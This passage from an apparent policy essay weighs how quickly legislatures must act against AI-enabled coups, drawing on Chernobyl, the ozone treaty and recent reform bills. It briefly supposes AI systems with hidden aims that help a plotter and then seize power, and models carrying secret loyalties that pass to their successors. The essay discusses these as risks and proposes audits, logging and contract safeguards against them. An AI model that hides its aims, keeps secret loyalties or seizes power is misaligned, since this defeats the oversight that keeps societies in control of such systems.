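Ordinary coups can be reversed even after they succeed. The Soviet plotters of 1991 lasted three days, and Ghana's soldiers eventually gave up power. Forethought fears that a successful AI-enabled coup would be permanent. A dictator could replace even close allies with loyal AI systems, leaving nobody inside the regime to turn against its leader, and those systems could keep pursuing the dictator's goals indefinitely. If the coup happened in the country with the most advanced AI, the dictator might come to dominate other countries too.

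This is speculative, because it assumes that the systems would stay loyal and keep working for decades. Forethought thinks that AI with hidden aims might help a plotter and then take power itself. Either way, legislators would not get another chance. Delaying reform is much harder to accept if the state could not recover from a successful coup.

Some mistakes may also be hard to undo. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development later. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Training such a model may take 10,000 or more specialized chips, but a single small cluster can run it, and nobody can prove that every copy is gone. He considers other problems reversible, such as the political influence of AI companies. He also warns that governments may not recognize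 the point of no return when they reach it.

His paper is about restraint in general, but the same reasoning applies to a power grab that uses a stolen or leaked model. A legislature could outlaw the model after the first attempt fails, but the next plotter might already have a copy.

Chan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about checks on power. They write that such protections "can take years to establish", so a government that waited for the capabilities to arrive would start too late. They want governments to prepare measures in advance and introduce them as evidence emerges. The 20 or so co-authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Davidson is also a co-author, so the paper's agreement with Forethought is not entirely independent.

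A few people think there is hardly any time left. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, said in his personal capacity that there was a reasonable chance that, within six months, a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the prediction of an overthrow that soon an outlier, and reports that most people with similar fears expect such extreme risks to be a few years away. If Christiano were right, even reform within seven months, as in South Korea, would be too slow.

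### When governments moved quickly

Governments can make law much faster than Congress did in 2021 and 2022 if the groundwork is ready. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government tried to hide the accident, but workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Soviet officials gave a full account only in August. Yet within five months of the explosion, governments had agreed on two conventions, one requiring countries to give early warning of a nuclear accident and the other on helping each other afterwards.

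They managed this because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, with treaty drafters on its staff and the Soviet Union among its members. Without it, hostile governments would first have had to agree on who could host the talks. By comparison, governments spent nine years negotiating the Convention on the Law of the Sea.

The two conventions adopted after Chernobyl required little of the countries that signed them, which did not have to close reactors or accept foreign inspectors. Governments did not adopt a binding treaty on the safety of nuclear power stations until 1994. The International Atomic Energy Agency was already in place when the Fukushima accident happened in 2011, but governments agreed only on a non-binding plan. A standing institution saves time, but governments still have to want strict rules. Rules against AI-enabled power grabs would be closer to the 1994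 treaty than to the Chernobyl conventions, because they would limit what powerful people may do.

The ozone treaty took longer. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers resisted regulation for about a decade. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol. By then the United Nations Environment Programme had set up a framework for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had developed substitutes and come to support limits.

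The Montreal Protocol, the best-known success of early preparation, still took about two years after the discovery of the ozone hole alarmed the public, roughly as long as the American reform. That was fast enough because nobody was trying to destroy the ozone layer before the treaty took effect. The protocol also started with modest cuts and let governments tighten them later, which suits a subject where the science keeps changing.

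A draft finished in advance could make national reform much faster. American senators released their draft bill in February 2022, 13 months after the attack, and Biden signed the final version about 11 months later. If a draft had been ready the day after the attack and Congress had moved at the same pace, reform would have taken about 11 months instead of 24. At four months per doubling, AI would have improved about sevenfold in that time, instead of 64-fold.

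A South Korean legislator introduced the martial law bill after 16 days, but the full defence committee approved it only after the president's party had lost the presidency. Spain's 1984 law also had to wait for an election. Having a draft ready doesn't shorten the time it takes to win a majority, so its sponsors also need to find supporters in several parties beforehand.

### Drafting first and legislating later

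One option between waiting for a failure and passing every safeguard at once is to write the laws now, build support for them, and pass them when there is a political opportunity. Politicians risk little at first, because they can discuss a limit on presidents before they have to vote on it. The approach also gives specialists time for what Kingdon called softening.

Governments would need to prepare people and institutions as well as a text. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends that states settle well before a crisis "who will act, and with what authority, resources, and expertise". It argues that governments predict particular disasters badly and that a plan for one scenario rarely works in another, so they should build abilities that would help in many. For AI-enabled seizures of power, these might include a team that can examine any model at short notice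 and a court that can sit overnight.

A draft bill may be out of date by the time anyone needs it. One written in 2026 to restrict drones might miss the systems that an army buys in 2028. Its sponsors could revise it every year, or let a regulator update the technical details, as the Montreal Protocol let governments tighten their first cuts to ozone-depleting chemicals. Rules that name no weapon, like South Korea's ban on interfering with the National Assembly's meetings, would go out of date more slowly.

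Leaders may also misuse powers prepared in advance. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly written control on AI research could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. A leader who survives a coup attempt could use such a power as Erdoğan used Turkey's emergency decrees. Drafters can reduce this danger by making each power expire after a few weeks unless the legislature renews it, and by letting a court end it sooner.

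The greatest weakness of the middle position is that the first serious attempt could succeed, so the political chance for reform may never come. Legislators could deal with this by passing a law that takes effect after an earlier event, such as the army buying its first fully autonomous units or tests showing that a model can carry out a large cyberattack without help. AI companies already make some voluntary "if-then" promises like this. A binding version would have to pass before the triggering event, but it might be easier to pass than an immediate restriction because it would impose no burden on anyone yet.

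### Which measures could wait

Legislators can wait to pass a rule that takes a power away until shortly before anyone could abuse it, but measures that produce evidence, trained people or alternative suppliers have to start earlier because those take time to create. The table applies this distinction to several proposals, most of them from Forethought. The judgements are this reference's own.

| Measure | Could a finished draft wait? | Reason |
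|---|---|---|
| Power to suspend a suspect model for a limited time | Yes | It works as soon as it passes, if the army has a replacement |
| Inquiry with access to a company's models and logs | Yes | Investigators start work only after an event |
| Rule that nobody alone can direct enough military AI for a coup | Until the army orders such systems | The rule affects how engineers design the chain of command |
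| Vote before any change to whom military AI obeys | Until the army orders such systems | A leader could make the change in secret |
| Logs of AI use, training records and copies of models | No | Nobody can record what has already happened |
| Audits for secret loyalties | No | A disloyal model can pass the loyalty on to its successors |
| Military AI from several independent companies | No | A rival supplier may take years to establish |
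| Use of AI to fix security flaws in government systems | No | A hacker could exploit them before a law passed |

Some of the work, such as preparing for audits, has to start early. Forethought wants auditors to see a model's training data, the code that produced it and the history of changes to that code. A company that discarded those records couldn't recreate them after a scandal. Auditors also need time and access. Mother Jones reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic judging how much AI was speeding up its research, and they could do so only with the company's permission. The auditors that six companies promised to hire under the White House accord could gain useful experience, but only if the companies give them enough access.

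Reform can sometimes start faster without a new law. Forethought points out that laws are hard to pass or repeal, while company rules are easy to adopt or drop. It considers contracts between governments and AI companies especially promising. A defence ministry could require a supplier to train its systems to follow the law, and neither side could change the terms alone. The ministry could include this requirement in its next purchase, without waiting for a legislature or a crisis.

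A company could also write into its model's published rules that the model must refuse to help insert a secret loyalty or get around the company's security. Within months, engineers could train the next version to follow that rule. An executive who wanted a loyal model would then have to remove the rule or train a version without it, and either step could alert colleagues if the company required several people to approve it.

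Contracts and company rules fail when both sides want to break them. A president and a friendly chief executive could agree to drop a clause from the next contract, and the public might never hear of it. Legislators could guard against that by passing a short law, before any attempt, that requires the ministry to send every such contract and any changes to it to members of all the main parties.
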